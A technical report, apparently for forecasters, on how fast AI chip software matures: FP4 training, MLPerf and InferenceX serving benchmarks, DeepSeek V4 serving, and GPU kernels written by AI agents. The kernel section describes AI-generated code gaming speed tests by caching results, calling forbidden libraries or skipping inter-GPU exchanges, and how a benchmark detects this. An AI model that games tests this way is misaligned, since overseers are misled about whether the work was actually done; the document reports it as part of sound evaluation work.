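According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA compared FP4 with BF16 by branching off at three points, switching to BF16 and continuing for 74 billion tokens, rather than by training a second copy in BF16. The average gap was below 0.4%. At the end of the last branch it was only 0.03%, but by then training had begun to diverge in both formats, so this figure is poor evidence that FP4 does no harm. It does suggest that FP4 was not sustaining the divergence.

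Methods for training in FP4 are still changing. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) write in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* that there is "still no definitive solution". Their improved recipe reduced the loss gap by 0.24 percentage points in a dense model and by 0.36 in a mixture-of-experts model. With every layer in FP4, the dense model still diverged after 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Format | Published | Training tokens | Loss gap |
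|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek test models, 16B and 230B | FP8 | December 2024 | about 1 trillion | under 0.25% |
| NVIDIA 12B | NVFP4 | September 2025 | 10 trillion | just over 1.5%, relative to FP8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550B | NVFP4 | June 2026 | 20 trillion | under 0.4%, from BF16 branches |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 8B | NVFP4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues, 30B | NVFP4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | under 0.81% |

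Nemotron 3 Super came out about 13 months after the first outside use of the B200, half the time that FP8 took. But NVIDIA designed both the chip and the format, whereas DeepSeek was a customer, so other laboratories may need longer.

Such late failures make this research slow. A kernel developer can time a new version in seconds, but training an 8-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 90 GPU-days at the NVFP4 speed NVIDIA measured for a similar-sized model. Agrusa and colleagues also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first.

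### What FP4 adds to training compute

NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* compares number formats for training Llama 3 8B, a dense model, on GB200s. The utilisation figures are relative to the peaks in the first table.

| Format | TFLOP/s per GPU | Speed relative to BF16 | Peak relative to BF16 | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | 1× | 1× | 47% |
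| MXFP8 | 1,540 | 1.32× | 2× | 31% |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.59× | 4× | 19% |

If a share f of the BF16 step becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Both measured speedups fit f ≈ 0.49, which means about half of the step behaves as if it got the full benefit of the narrower format. Even an infinitely fast format would only roughly double the overall speed. The fit is partly luck, because the NVFP4 run kept four layers in BF16 but also processed twice as many texts at once.

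Lower accuracy can cancel some of this gain. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, an 8-billion-parameter model's final loss was about 2.5% higher in MXFP4 than in BF16, and 1.5% higher in NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4, so closing a gap of one percentage point took about a third more training. At the same rate, NVFP4 would need 1.36^1.5 ≈ 1.59 times as many tokens to match BF16, which would cancel its entire speed advantage on Llama 3 8B. If the gap were 0.4%, NVFP4 would need only 13% more tokens.

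This is a rough extrapolation, since the exchange rate changes with model size and training length. Benchmark scores also worsened less than the loss did. But a forecaster who counts FP4's full speedup and assumes no drop in accuracy will probably overstate effective compute.

### MLPerf Training rounds 5.0 to 6.0

MLPerf runs have to reach a set quality, so a fast format gives no advantage if models learn poorly in it. In round 5.0 (June 2025), NVIDIA took 121 minutes to train Llama 3.1 405B on 512 GB200s and 269 minutes on 512 H100s, using FP8 on both. In round 5.1, about five months later, NVIDIA switched to NVFP4 and added the GB300. The speeds below come from NVIDIA's comparison of the two rounds.

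| System and round | Format | Speed relative to H100 | Peak relative to H100 in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 5.0 | FP8 | 1× | 1× |
| GB200, 5.0 | FP8 | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| GB200, 5.1 | NVFP4 | 3.2× | 5.1× |
| GB300, 5.1 | NVFP4 | 4.2× | 7.6× |

The GB200 thus became about 1.4 times as fast between rounds, and the GB300 was 1.3 times as fast as the improved GB200. NVIDIA does not separate FP4's effect from that of other software changes. On Llama 3 8B, NVFP4 was 1.2 times as fast as MXFP8. If that also held for the larger model, FP4 would account for about half of the GB200's gain. Its share may be higher, because matrix multiplication takes up more of the computing time in larger models.

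Round 6.0, in June 2026, added DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page puts the GB300 at up to 1.6 times the speed of the GB200 at the same scale, which NVIDIA attributes to more memory and a larger power budget. None of the software gains it lists for DeepSeek-V3 involve FP4. Besides the 8% from fused kernels and CUDA graphs, NVIDIA gained 8% from hiding communication behind computation, 5% from faster routing and 4% from better-balanced pipeline stages. Multiplied together, these gains give a speedup of 1.27 times, which matches the GB300's whole improvement on this model over the preceding three months. NVIDIA also moved attention to MXFP8 but gives no separate figure for that change.

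AMD first submitted FP4 results in round 6.0. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMD's MI355X trained Llama 3.1 8B 13% faster than in the previous round and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B 19% faster. The chip's FP4 peak is about twice its FP8 peak, yet the gains were only this large even with other kernel improvements included. Fine-tuning in MXFP4 alone missed the quality target, so AMD switched to FP8 partway through the run. AMD also found that stochastic rounding and randomised Hadamard transforms, both of which NVIDIA's recipe relies on, failed to stabilise training, and it used a fixed transform instead. A method that works for one format and model may therefore not work for another.

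These results come from vendors who tune their software for the tests. For round 5.0, NVIDIA split the model to suit the exact number of GPUs and sped up the backward pass of attention for the benchmark's text length. The vendors also write their own explanations, which MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, publishes in *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) with a note that they do not reflect its views.

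The runs are also short. At NVIDIA's highest reported speed of 1,960 TFLOP/s per GPU, the 121-minute run could process only about 3 billion tokens, so a recipe that fails after 300 billion tokens could still pass.

### Attention in four bits

NVIDIA's training recipe keeps attention itself in BF16. Researchers were still working out how to use FP4 for attention in the autumn of 2026, about a year and a half after the first outside use of the B200. This is difficult because FP4 speeds up the two matrix multiplications but not the softmax between them.

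In *MpFA*, Deng, Fang and Dong (2026) used NVFP4 for the first multiplication, of queries and keys, and tried three formats for the second, of softmax weights and values. Counting only tensor core time, the two multiplications together should have run 4 times as fast as in BF16 with NVFP4 for the second, and 2.67 times as fast with FP8. But the whole kernel ran at 0.87 times the BF16 speed with NVFP4 and 1.38 times with FP8. NVFP4 requires extra steps that FP8 avoids. Because the softmax produces its weights inside the kernel, the kernel has to find the largest weight in every block, compute a scale factor and move the results to another memory before the second multiplication can start.

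*Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* avoids part of the problem by mapping each score directly to one of the eight FP4 values, without computing an accurate exponential for most scores. The method's forward pass was up to 2.13 times as fast as in BF16 in favourable cases, with no causal mask and with inputs already in 4 bits. With 8-bit formats for the gradients, a complete training step for an 8-billion-parameter model was at most 1.14 times as fast. Every training run with softmax weights and values in MXFP4 diverged.

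Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev (November 2026) also found in *FLAMIA* that training attention entirely in 4 bits was slower than keeping most of it in 8 bits. On a B200, their MXFP8 kernels ran the forward and backward passes 1.10 to 1.40 times as fast as the best alternative. If a run spends a tenth of its time on attention, a 1.40-times speedup would save about 3% of the total time.

They also describe an error that ordinary tests can miss. If several tokens share a scale factor, a large value in a later token can raise the factor and change how the earlier values round. This leaks information from later tokens to earlier ones despite the causal mask, and a model can learn to exploit it. In their experiments, a model trained with a leaking kernel had a lower loss when evaluated with the same kernel, but did worse with exact attention.

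## Serving models on Nvidia and AMD accelerators

Serving, or inference, means running a trained model to answer requests. Serving software has often improved faster than training software, with gains of two to five times within months on the same chips. Inference speed also affects training, because in reinforcement learning a model spends part of its training time generating the text it learns from.

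### Prefill, decode and speed per user

Serving a request takes two phases. In prefill, the accelerators process the whole prompt at once, much like a forward pass in training, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. They also store every token's keys and values in memory as the KV cache. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so for every token the accelerators must reread the model's active parameters and the request's KV cache from memory.

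In FP8, each parameter takes up one byte and is used in two operations per token. A B200 can perform at most 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second and has a memory bandwidth of 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, so under the roofline model it needs about 560 operations per byte to keep its tensor cores busy. Generating tokens for a single request involves only 2 operations per byte, which caps utilisation below 0.4%.

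Operators therefore process many requests in one batch and use each parameter they read for all of them. For a dense model, about 280 simultaneous requests would balance arithmetic and memory traffic. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token would need about 9,000, because each expert processes only one token in 32. Wide expert parallelism spreads the experts over dozens of GPUs and pools their requests to get closer to these batch sizes. Batching doesn't reduce KV cache traffic, because every request has its own cache.

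Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Comparing two chips or two software versions is therefore of little use unless both serve each user at the same speed.

Two other techniques improve this trade-off. Disaggregated serving runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs so that new prompts don't interrupt the decoding of other requests. Speculative decoding drafts a few tokens with little compute, then checks them in one pass of the full model, so reading the parameters once can yield several tokens. DeepSeek's models can use multi-token prediction to produce the drafts. Speculative decoding helps most with small batches, when the tensor cores would otherwise be partly idle.

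### InferenceX

Many of the serving results with recorded dates come from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. SemiAnalysis reruns it as engineers update the serving software, and its *Historical Trends* page plots throughput over time at a fixed speed per user. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that a full run uses close to 1,000 GPUs.

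The standard test has prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. A newer test, AgentX, replays real programming sessions by AI agents. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the median prompt had 88,000 tokens and the median answer had 413, so the two tests put very different demands on memory and software.

NVIDIA and AMD both give SemiAnalysis access to hardware, and their engineers help tune the benchmark's settings. The results are therefore closer to what a chip maker's specialists can achieve with public software than to what an average customer gets. The benchmark also leaves out the large laboratories' private software. For much of its first months, AMD's runs used private builds, and Patel and colleagues warn against comparing those runs with ones made after January 2026.

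### DeepSeek R1 on unchanged hardware

NVIDIA reports that a GB200 rack produced four times as many tokens per megawatt in January 2026 as in October 2025. The rack was serving DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model the same size as DeepSeek-V3, with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. In October, after seven to nine months of volume deployment, the software was getting a quarter of the throughput it would reach three months later, at least at the speed per user that NVIDIA chose.

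According to Mujtaba, NVIDIA made 38 major optimisations. To make them, it simulated over 250,000 configurations and used 1.4 million GPU-hours for testing, equivalent to about 480 GPUs running nonstop for four months. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) puts the full cost of owning a GB200 at $1.84 per hour, so the testing cost about $2.6 million, less than the price of one rack. Engineers' time was probably scarcer than chip time. NVIDIA says over 90% of the optimisations also work for other models.

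The fourfold gain is a best case. A summary of NVIDIA (2026), a January post on the same software, gives a gain of up to 2.8 times per GPU over three months. A rack's power budget doesn't change with its software, so the two figures presumably come from different workloads or speeds per user.

Data from Ibarra and colleagues provide a check on these figures. The researchers compare the cost per token on a Rubin rack with the cost on a GB200 rack, once using the GB200's 2025 software and once using its July 2026 software. Dividing one ratio by the other cancels out the Rubin cost and leaves the GB200's improvement between the two software versions.

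| Speed per user (tokens per second) | Rubin's cost advantage over GB200 with 2025 software | Rubin's cost advantage over GB200 with July 2026 software | Implied GB200 software gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | just over 2× | 1.5× | about 1.4× |
| 150 | nearly 8× | between 1.5× and 3× | 2.7× to 5.3× |
| 200 | 5× | 3× | about 1.7× |

A fourfold gain is therefore plausible in the middle of the range, but a company serving users at lower speeds would have gained much less. These runs used longer prompts than NVIDIA's, and the 2025 figures come from CoreWeave rather than InferenceX.

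MLPerf also has an inference suite, which includes a server test where requests arrive at random and the system has to answer within a time limit. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 processed 2,907 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek R1 when it first appeared in this test in September 2025. It says that by April 2026, Nebius had reached up to 2.7 times that on the same type of rack, or roughly 7,800 tokens per second per GPU.

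InferenceX recorded smaller gains on other systems. Between October 2025 and February 2026, throughput per B200 doubled at some speeds with SGLang, an open-source serving engine. The older H200 did not improve in four months with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own engine. Patel and colleagues say the H200 was already close to its theoretical limit for this workload.

### DeepSeek V4 and the 100-fold gain

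DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model on 24 April 2026. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion per token, and a new form of attention that compresses the KV cache. Existing attention kernels did not support this design, so the software was immature again even on chips that had been on the market for a year or more.

Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked the model for its first six weeks and found that its performance on AMD's MI355X, a competitor of the B200, improved more than 100-fold in 26 days. On the first day, the chip generated only 1 to 2 tokens per second for each user, which they call unusable. AMD's software could not yet run the model's FP4 weights and fell back on generic PyTorch operations where it lacked dedicated kernels. Most of the gain came from replacing these fallbacks.

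SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* lists the individual measurements. The gains vary widely depending on what one holds constant. Throughput is in tokens per second per GPU, counting both prompt and answer tokens.

| Comparison | Earlier result | Result on 21 May | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: 8 requests at once, then 256 | 20.4 (25 April, FP8) | 2,256 | 110.5× |
| Highest throughput on each date | 67.4 (25 April, FP8) | 2,256 | 33.5× |
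| 8 requests at once on both dates | 20.4 (25 April, FP8) | 348 | 17× |
| 10 tokens per second per user on both dates | 169 (2 May, FP4) | 2,162 | 12.8× |

The headline figure is correct for its operating point, and each user's speed rose from 2.4 to 9.4 tokens per second. But the later run handled 32 times as many requests at once, which the first version of the software could not do at any tolerable speed. The last row is the most useful for a forecaster because it compares results in the same number format at the same speed. Its 13-fold gain in 19 days is still very large, and mainly reflects how little of the software existed at the start.

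NVIDIA's chips started well ahead. SGLang and vLLM, another open-source engine, both ran the model on them the day it was released. At 50 tokens per second per user, the B200 went from about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt to nearly 500,000 by 5 June, a roughly 1.7-fold gain. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports that the GB300 rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per GPU at roughly the same speed per user. Part of this fivefold gain came from multi-token prediction, which the April software did not use.

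NVIDIA's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, did worse than the open-source ones. One of its kernels assumed that each token's vector had 4,096 entries, but V4 Pro's has 7,168. When this caused an error, NVIDIA's engineers deleted the check that reported it. For more than a week, the engine produced corrupted text when running the model with default settings, without reporting a problem, until SemiAnalysis wrote a fix.

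Users outside Nvidia had had the B200 for over a year when V4 appeared, so the chip's software would have counted as mature by the measure used for attention kernels. A new model design can therefore make software lag again on old hardware, as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 did in training. This time the software caught up in weeks rather than months, because the serving engines and most of the lower-level software already worked on the chip.

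### How close decode comes to the memory limit

For a single user, memory bandwidth gives a simple upper limit on speed. An eight-GPU B200 server can read 64 TB per second in total. GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model by the Chinese company Z.ai, needs about 21 GB of active parameters per token in NVFP4:

64,000 GB per second / 21 GB per token ≈ 3,047 tokens per second

SemiAnalysis notes that GPUs fall far short of this limit, mainly because of delays between kernels. A conventional serving engine launches thousands of kernels one after another, and each writes its intermediate results to main memory. With a large batch, these delays are small compared with the useful work, but with one user they take up most of the time. CUDA graphs speed up the launches but leave the kernels separate.

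TileRT, an open-source engine, removes the boundaries between kernels by compiling the whole decode computation into a single kernel that stays on the GPUs. Some groups of threads in that kernel load data while others compute or communicate. Whole GPUs can also specialise. For GLM-5.1's attention, one of the eight GPUs selects which earlier tokens are relevant, and the other seven do the attention arithmetic.

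In August 2026, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and 340 with prompts of about 8,000. These runs used FP8, in which the active parameters take up 42 GB, so the limit to compare them with is about 1,524 tokens per second, half the FP4 limit of 3,047.

| Result in FP8 | Tokens per second for one user | Time per token | Share of the FP8 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
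| Memory limit, eight B200s | 1,524 | 0.7 ms | 100% |
| TileRT, 1,000-token prompts | 494 | 2.0 ms | 32% |
| TileRT, 8,000-token prompts | 340 | 2.9 ms | 22% |
| Fastest conventional engine, B300, 8,000-token prompts | 114 | 8.8 ms | 7% |

The last row assumes eight B300s, which have the same memory bandwidth as eight B200s. Even the FP8 limit is approximate. It leaves out the KV cache, which adds memory traffic as the text grows. Speculative decoding would raise the limit, because the model could produce several tokens each time it reads its parameters. The conventional engine used this technique, but SemiAnalysis doesn't say whether TileRT did.

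TileRT was therefore three times as fast as the best conventional software in the same format, about 17 months after the first outside use of the B200. The length of the lag depends on the operating point as well as the chip. Engineers had concentrated on large batches, which brought in most of the revenue, and left single-user speed far below what the hardware allowed.

Some of the remaining gap will probably persist. SemiAnalysis notes that memory bandwidth grows two to three times with each generation, while memory latency, the delay before requested data arrives, has not improved. If a chip with 2.8 times the bandwidth cut TileRT's reading time from 0.7 to 0.2 milliseconds but left the other 1.4 milliseconds unchanged, a single user would get only about 1.3 times the speed.

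TileRT also gives up total throughput and flexibility. It serves one request at a time per server and delivers 160 tokens per second per GPU, while a GB300 rack with conventional software can deliver 240 per GPU when each user gets 154 tokens per second. Its developers must plan a separate schedule for each model design, and the public version supports only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Z.ai and Xiaomi still use it for premium high-speed services.

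### AMD's MI355X

On paper, the MI355X is slightly better than the B200:

| | MI355X | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | 2,516 | 2,250 |
| Dense FP8 peak (TFLOP/s) | 5,033 | 4,500 |
| Dense FP4 peak (TFLOP/s) | 10,066 | 9,000 |
| Memory | 288 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs in the server | 576 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

In May 2026, Nvidia's B200 served DeepSeek V4 with four to five times the throughput of AMD's MI355X at 15 to 30 tokens per second per user, using the same engine, number format and number of GPUs. A forecaster counting H100-equivalents would have rated the MI355X 12% above the B200. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap in throughput almost entirely to software. The slower links between AMD's GPUs may explain a little of it, but they cannot account for a factor of four.

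In February 2026, Patel and colleagues had identified AMD's main weakness as combining inference optimizations. Large AI companies use disaggregated serving, wide expert parallelism and 4-bit formats together, but on the MI355X many such techniques worked well only separately. With disaggregated serving in FP8, the MI355X was competitive with a B200 running SGLang, although a B200 running TensorRT-LLM was faster than either. With disaggregated serving in FP4, the MI355X fell far behind. At higher speeds per user, disaggregated serving was even slower than running everything on one server, although theoretical models predicted a large gain.

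Such combinations are hard because each technique changes the requirements for the others. Wide expert parallelism requires communication kernels that spread tokens over many servers. FP4 requires those kernels to handle packed 4-bit numbers and their scale factors too, and disaggregated serving moves the KV cache between GPUs at the same time. A developer who has optimised each technique separately may still lack a fast kernel for the combination. Tests of one technique at a time would therefore have overstated how mature AMD's software was.

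AMD made fast progress from this low base. Its throughput on DeepSeek R1 in FP4 nearly doubled between December 2025 and January 2026. Public software improved more slowly than AMD's own versions. In February, the current official release of vLLM still crashed on the MI355X, so InferenceX used an old modified version. In late May, most optimisations for DeepSeek V4 existed only in a separate branch of SGLang. SemiAnalysis estimated that users of the main version would get about a tenth of the published speed.

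By August 2026, the MI355X matched the B200 running vLLM in performance per dollar on AgentX, although the B200 running SGLang was still ahead. On 21 August, new vLLM optimisations by NVIDIA and Inferact, a company founded by vLLM's developers, put the B200 ahead again, according to SemiAnalysis. AMD had nearly closed the gap that existed in May, but NVIDIA's software was improving too.

NVIDIA has had trouble with combinations as well. SemiAnalysis found that B200s and B300s in ordinary servers beat the same generation of chips in NVL72 racks on AgentX with MiniMax M3. The bottleneck was the router in Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for distributing requests across many GPUs.

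### Google and Huawei

There is much less comparable data on other chips. Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that Google submitted its TPU v6e to MLPerf's inference tests in April 2025 but had not submitted the newer TPUv7 by April 2026. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis was still promising TPUv7 results for InferenceX. Google runs its own models on TPUs with its own software, so the lack of public results doesn't mean the software is immature.

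Huawei had working software for DeepSeek V4 on release day. It published optimised kernels for its Ascend 950DT chip, and DeepSeek has served part of its traffic on Huawei chips since the release. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software worked on the first day. Shan and colleagues think that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Huawei's chips in mind, which would have given Huawei's engineers a head start.

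Shan and colleagues planned to compare the 950DT with NVIDIA's chips under identical conditions but had not published throughput figures by June. Huawei's own figures can't be compared directly because they give the time per decode step rather than per token. Users have to convert them using the average number of draft tokens the model accepts in their own application.

### First measurements on Vera Rubin

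Before the chips were available, NVIDIA projected that Rubin would deliver up to 10 times the throughput per megawatt for mixture-of-experts models. In July 2026, CoreWeave published the first measurements, from a pre-production rack serving DeepSeek R1. The measurements matched the projection at about 150 tokens per second per user, but only when the baseline was a GB200 running 2025 software. Ibarra and colleagues compared the results, which they had not verified, with InferenceX data for a GB300 running current software.

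NVIDIA ran AgentX itself in August and published the results while SemiAnalysis' review was still pending. In September, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reported AgentX results from SemiAnalysis without saying who had run the tests. That month, MLCommons also published NVIDIA's first Rubin submission to MLPerf Inference, as a preview because the system was not yet generally available. The ratios to the GB300 come from NVIDIA, according to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026).

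| Workload | Speed per user (tokens per second) | Compared with | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, CoreWeave | about 150 | GB200, 2025 software | 10× per megawatt |
| DeepSeek R1, CoreWeave | up to 100 | GB300, July 2026 software | about 2× per megawatt |
| DeepSeek R1, CoreWeave | about 200 | GB300, July 2026 software | about 4× per megawatt |
| DeepSeek V4 on AgentX, NVIDIA | 160 | GB300 | up to 30× per megawatt |
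| AgentX, SemiAnalysis | 170 | GB300 | up to 67× per dollar |
| DeepSeek R1, MLPerf | within MLPerf's limits | GB300 | up to 2.5× throughput |
| Qwen3-VL, MLPerf | within MLPerf's limits | GB300 | up to 3.7× throughput |

The ratios of 30 and 67 probably come from speeds at which the GB300 can barely serve the model. In CoreWeave's test, Rubin's lead reached 5.4 times at 300 tokens per second per user, the highest tested speed at which the GB300 still worked. At 350 the GB300 could not serve any users, so the ratio would be infinite. The same AgentX results that include the factor of 67 also imply that Rubin would earn only 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the best GB300 configuration. For a forecaster who needs a single number for Rubin, the factors of 2 to 4 are a better starting point. Rubin's memory bandwidth, 2.8 times the GB300's, also falls in that range.

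In November 2026, NVIDIA also submitted Rubin results to MLPerf Endpoints, a new benchmark for serving AI agents. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Rubin delivered more than 10 times the throughput per watt of the previous generation. The benchmark had no earlier round, so it can't show how much either system's software has improved.

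The best server result per accelerator on MLPerf's older DeepSeek R1 test rose 5.7-fold in the year to September 2026, electrikman.ru reports. Nebius had already achieved a 2.7-fold gain by April without changing the hardware. If both figures start from the same GB300 result, Rubin and all software improvements after April together added a factor of about 2.1, less than the first six months of software work on the GB300.

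Rubin's software will probably mature faster than Blackwell's did. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, whereas engineers had to rewrite the H100's fastest kernels for Blackwell. Serving can therefore start at a reasonable speed, but reaching full speed will take new kernels that use Rubin's features, such as skipping half of the attention scores and storing weights in about 3 bits. CoreWeave does not appear to have skipped attention scores to get its results, and NVIDIA has published no data on how much doing so reduces accuracy. Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman, the generation after Rubin, to require another large rewrite.

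## Kernels written by AI

Much of the software lag is the time experts spend rewriting kernels for a new chip. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN's attention kernels each took months of manual optimisation on Blackwell. AI systems that did this work in days would shorten the lag. By autumn 2026, the best AI systems matched or beat expert kernels on the B200 in many tests, but all those tests came at least a year after the chip was first used outside Nvidia.

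### The search loop

Kernel writing suits automated search because a computer can score the result. A language model proposes code, a compiler translates it, and a test program runs it on the target chip. The test program compares the output with that of a slow but trusted reference version, then measures the running time. The model uses the compiler errors, wrong outputs or timing to write the next version.

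In older systems, a fixed program picks an earlier kernel, prompts a language model for one modified version and scores it. Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA let a coding agent run the whole process. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to its earlier kernels, NVIDIA's hardware documentation and the source code of FlashAttention-4. It chose when to compile, test or profile. A kernel with wrong outputs scored zero, however fast it was. In seven days the agent tried more than 500 ideas for speeding up attention on the B200 and kept 40 versions.

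The agent's largest measured gain came from removing a check. Version 19 of its kernel tested in every round whether the running output needed rescaling, which made threads wait for each other. Version 20 always computes a scale factor and sets it to 1 if no rescaling is needed. The extra arithmetic takes almost no time, and removing the check also let the kernel use a faster form of memory synchronisation. Throughput rose by 8.1% for attention without a mask and by 1.6% for causal attention.

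Such searches use a lot of computation. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a set of B200 kernels that general coding agents produced using about 1.9 billion tokens and no hand-written code in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

### How tests mislead

Many published speedups are measured against PyTorch's standard operations, a baseline that can be very slow for unusual operations. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 tasks from production software such as vLLM and timed both a PyTorch version and an expert kernel for each on a B200. The expert kernels were about 42 times as fast as the PyTorch versions on average. Kernels by Claude Opus 4.8 were 25 times as fast as PyTorch, but only 59% as fast as the expert kernels.

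The measured speedup also depends on what is timed. In *CAKE*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite for Blackwell a mixture-of-experts kernel that other programmers had written for the H100. Timed from the program's call to the result, the rewritten kernel was up to 6.2 times as fast as a version derived from NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. In GPU time it was only 1.2 times as fast. Most of the difference came from launching fewer separate pieces of work, a saving that a serving engine may already have made with CUDA graphs.

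A search that rewards speed can also produce code that passes the test without doing the required computation. A kernel might save its first result and return it on later calls, call an existing library, or skip an exchange between GPUs. Li and colleagues therefore ran each kernel repeatedly on new inputs, searched the code and its linked libraries for forbidden calls, and inspected the traffic between GPUs. They counted any violation as a failure, even if the output was correct. Such checks catch crude shortcuts better than subtle faults, such as the leak of information through shared scale factors in 4-bit attention.

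Comparing a kernel with the hardware's theoretical limit requires no expert kernel, but it assumes the algorithm stays the same. One of Li and colleagues' tasks is a step of the Muon optimiser that repeatedly multiplies a large rectangular matrix. The direct method takes ten multiplications involving this matrix, while an expert's rearrangement takes four and does the rest on smaller square matrices. Some kernels that used such rearrangements ran faster than the supposed limit, so the scoring formula gave them scores above 100% or below zero.

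### AlphaEvolve and CUDABench

An early production result came from AlphaEvolve, a search system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov and colleagues reported that it found better rules for choosing tile sizes in a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. If the kernel took up a share f of training time, then:

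f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, so f ≈ 5%

Even if the kernel AlphaEvolve tuned had taken no time to run, training time would have fallen by only about 5%. The saving in labour was larger, because the search took days instead of the months engineers had needed. But the kernel already worked well, and tuning such a kernel is easier than writing one for an unfamiliar chip.

Models did much worse when they had to write kernels from a description and got no feedback. *CUDABench* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 tasks in March 2026 and scored each kernel by its share of the roofline limit. Given detailed instructions on how to use the hardware (the first level), the best three models scored 40.1% to 40.9%. Given little more than the name of the task (the third level), the best model scored 29.8%.

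Zhu and colleagues conclude that the kernels leave about 60% of the GPU's resources unused, but that figure counts failed kernels as zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the top scorer, got only 79.8% of the first-level tasks right, so its working kernels averaged 51% of the GPU's limit. Some tasks were also too small for any kernel to come near that limit. One transforms a signal of 8,192 numbers, which requires moving about 64 KB. The test GPU's memory could do that in a tenth of a microsecond, which is less time than it takes to start a kernel. The test GPU was an A40, from the same generation as the A100, so the results are weak evidence about kernels for Blackwell.

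### Against expert kernels on Blackwell

The attention kernel from the seven-day search reached 1,668 TFLOP/s on a B200, or 74% of the chip's peak. It was up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. With shorter texts and no mask, the three were equally fast within measurement error. The agent took another 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one set of keys and values.

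The agent could read part of the code it outperformed, and these gains were small because experts had already done most of the optimization. Operations with a shorter history of optimization left more room for improvement. Chen and colleagues' agent sped up Gated DeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention, by up to 4.1 times relative to an open-source library. In 24-hour searches, it beat the existing kernels by 60% for an FP8 mixture-of-experts layer and by 10% for a 4-bit matrix multiplication.

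CAKE, a compiler and toolset from NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University for agents that write kernels, followed in August 2026. Ye and colleagues used it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce eleven expert kernels, which the agents could read. Ten were at least as fast as the originals, and the eleventh reached 96.5% of the original's speed. The two largest gains were 27%, while FlashAttention-4's forward pass ran 0.5% faster and its backward pass 4.7% faster.

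In October, Li and colleagues, from Alibaba and two Chinese universities, published a test in which models had no access to expert code. Each model had 350 turns per task and had to write in Triton. In a second run, it also received a written explanation of the expert's algorithm, data flow and low-level tricks.

| Model | Speed relative to expert kernels | With the expert's design explained |
|---|---|---|
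| GPT-6 Astra | 1.15× | 1.43× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59× | 0.99× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56× | 0.86× |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.51× | 0.58× |
| Kimi K3 | 0.50× | 0.59× |

The last two models failed some tasks, and each failure counted as a fixed low speed. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was twice as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company was already using on its own kernels in July. Astra's lead over the experts may partly reflect specialisation. The models could tailor each kernel to the three or so known configurations in its task, whereas a library kernel has to handle whatever its users pass to it.

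GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 56% of expert speed here but matched almost every expert kernel with CAKE. The tasks differ, but access to expert code and better tools probably explains much of the improvement. Human help also mattered in a contest for B200 kernels, where *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (July 2026) found that fully autonomous agents produced slower kernels than agents working with people.

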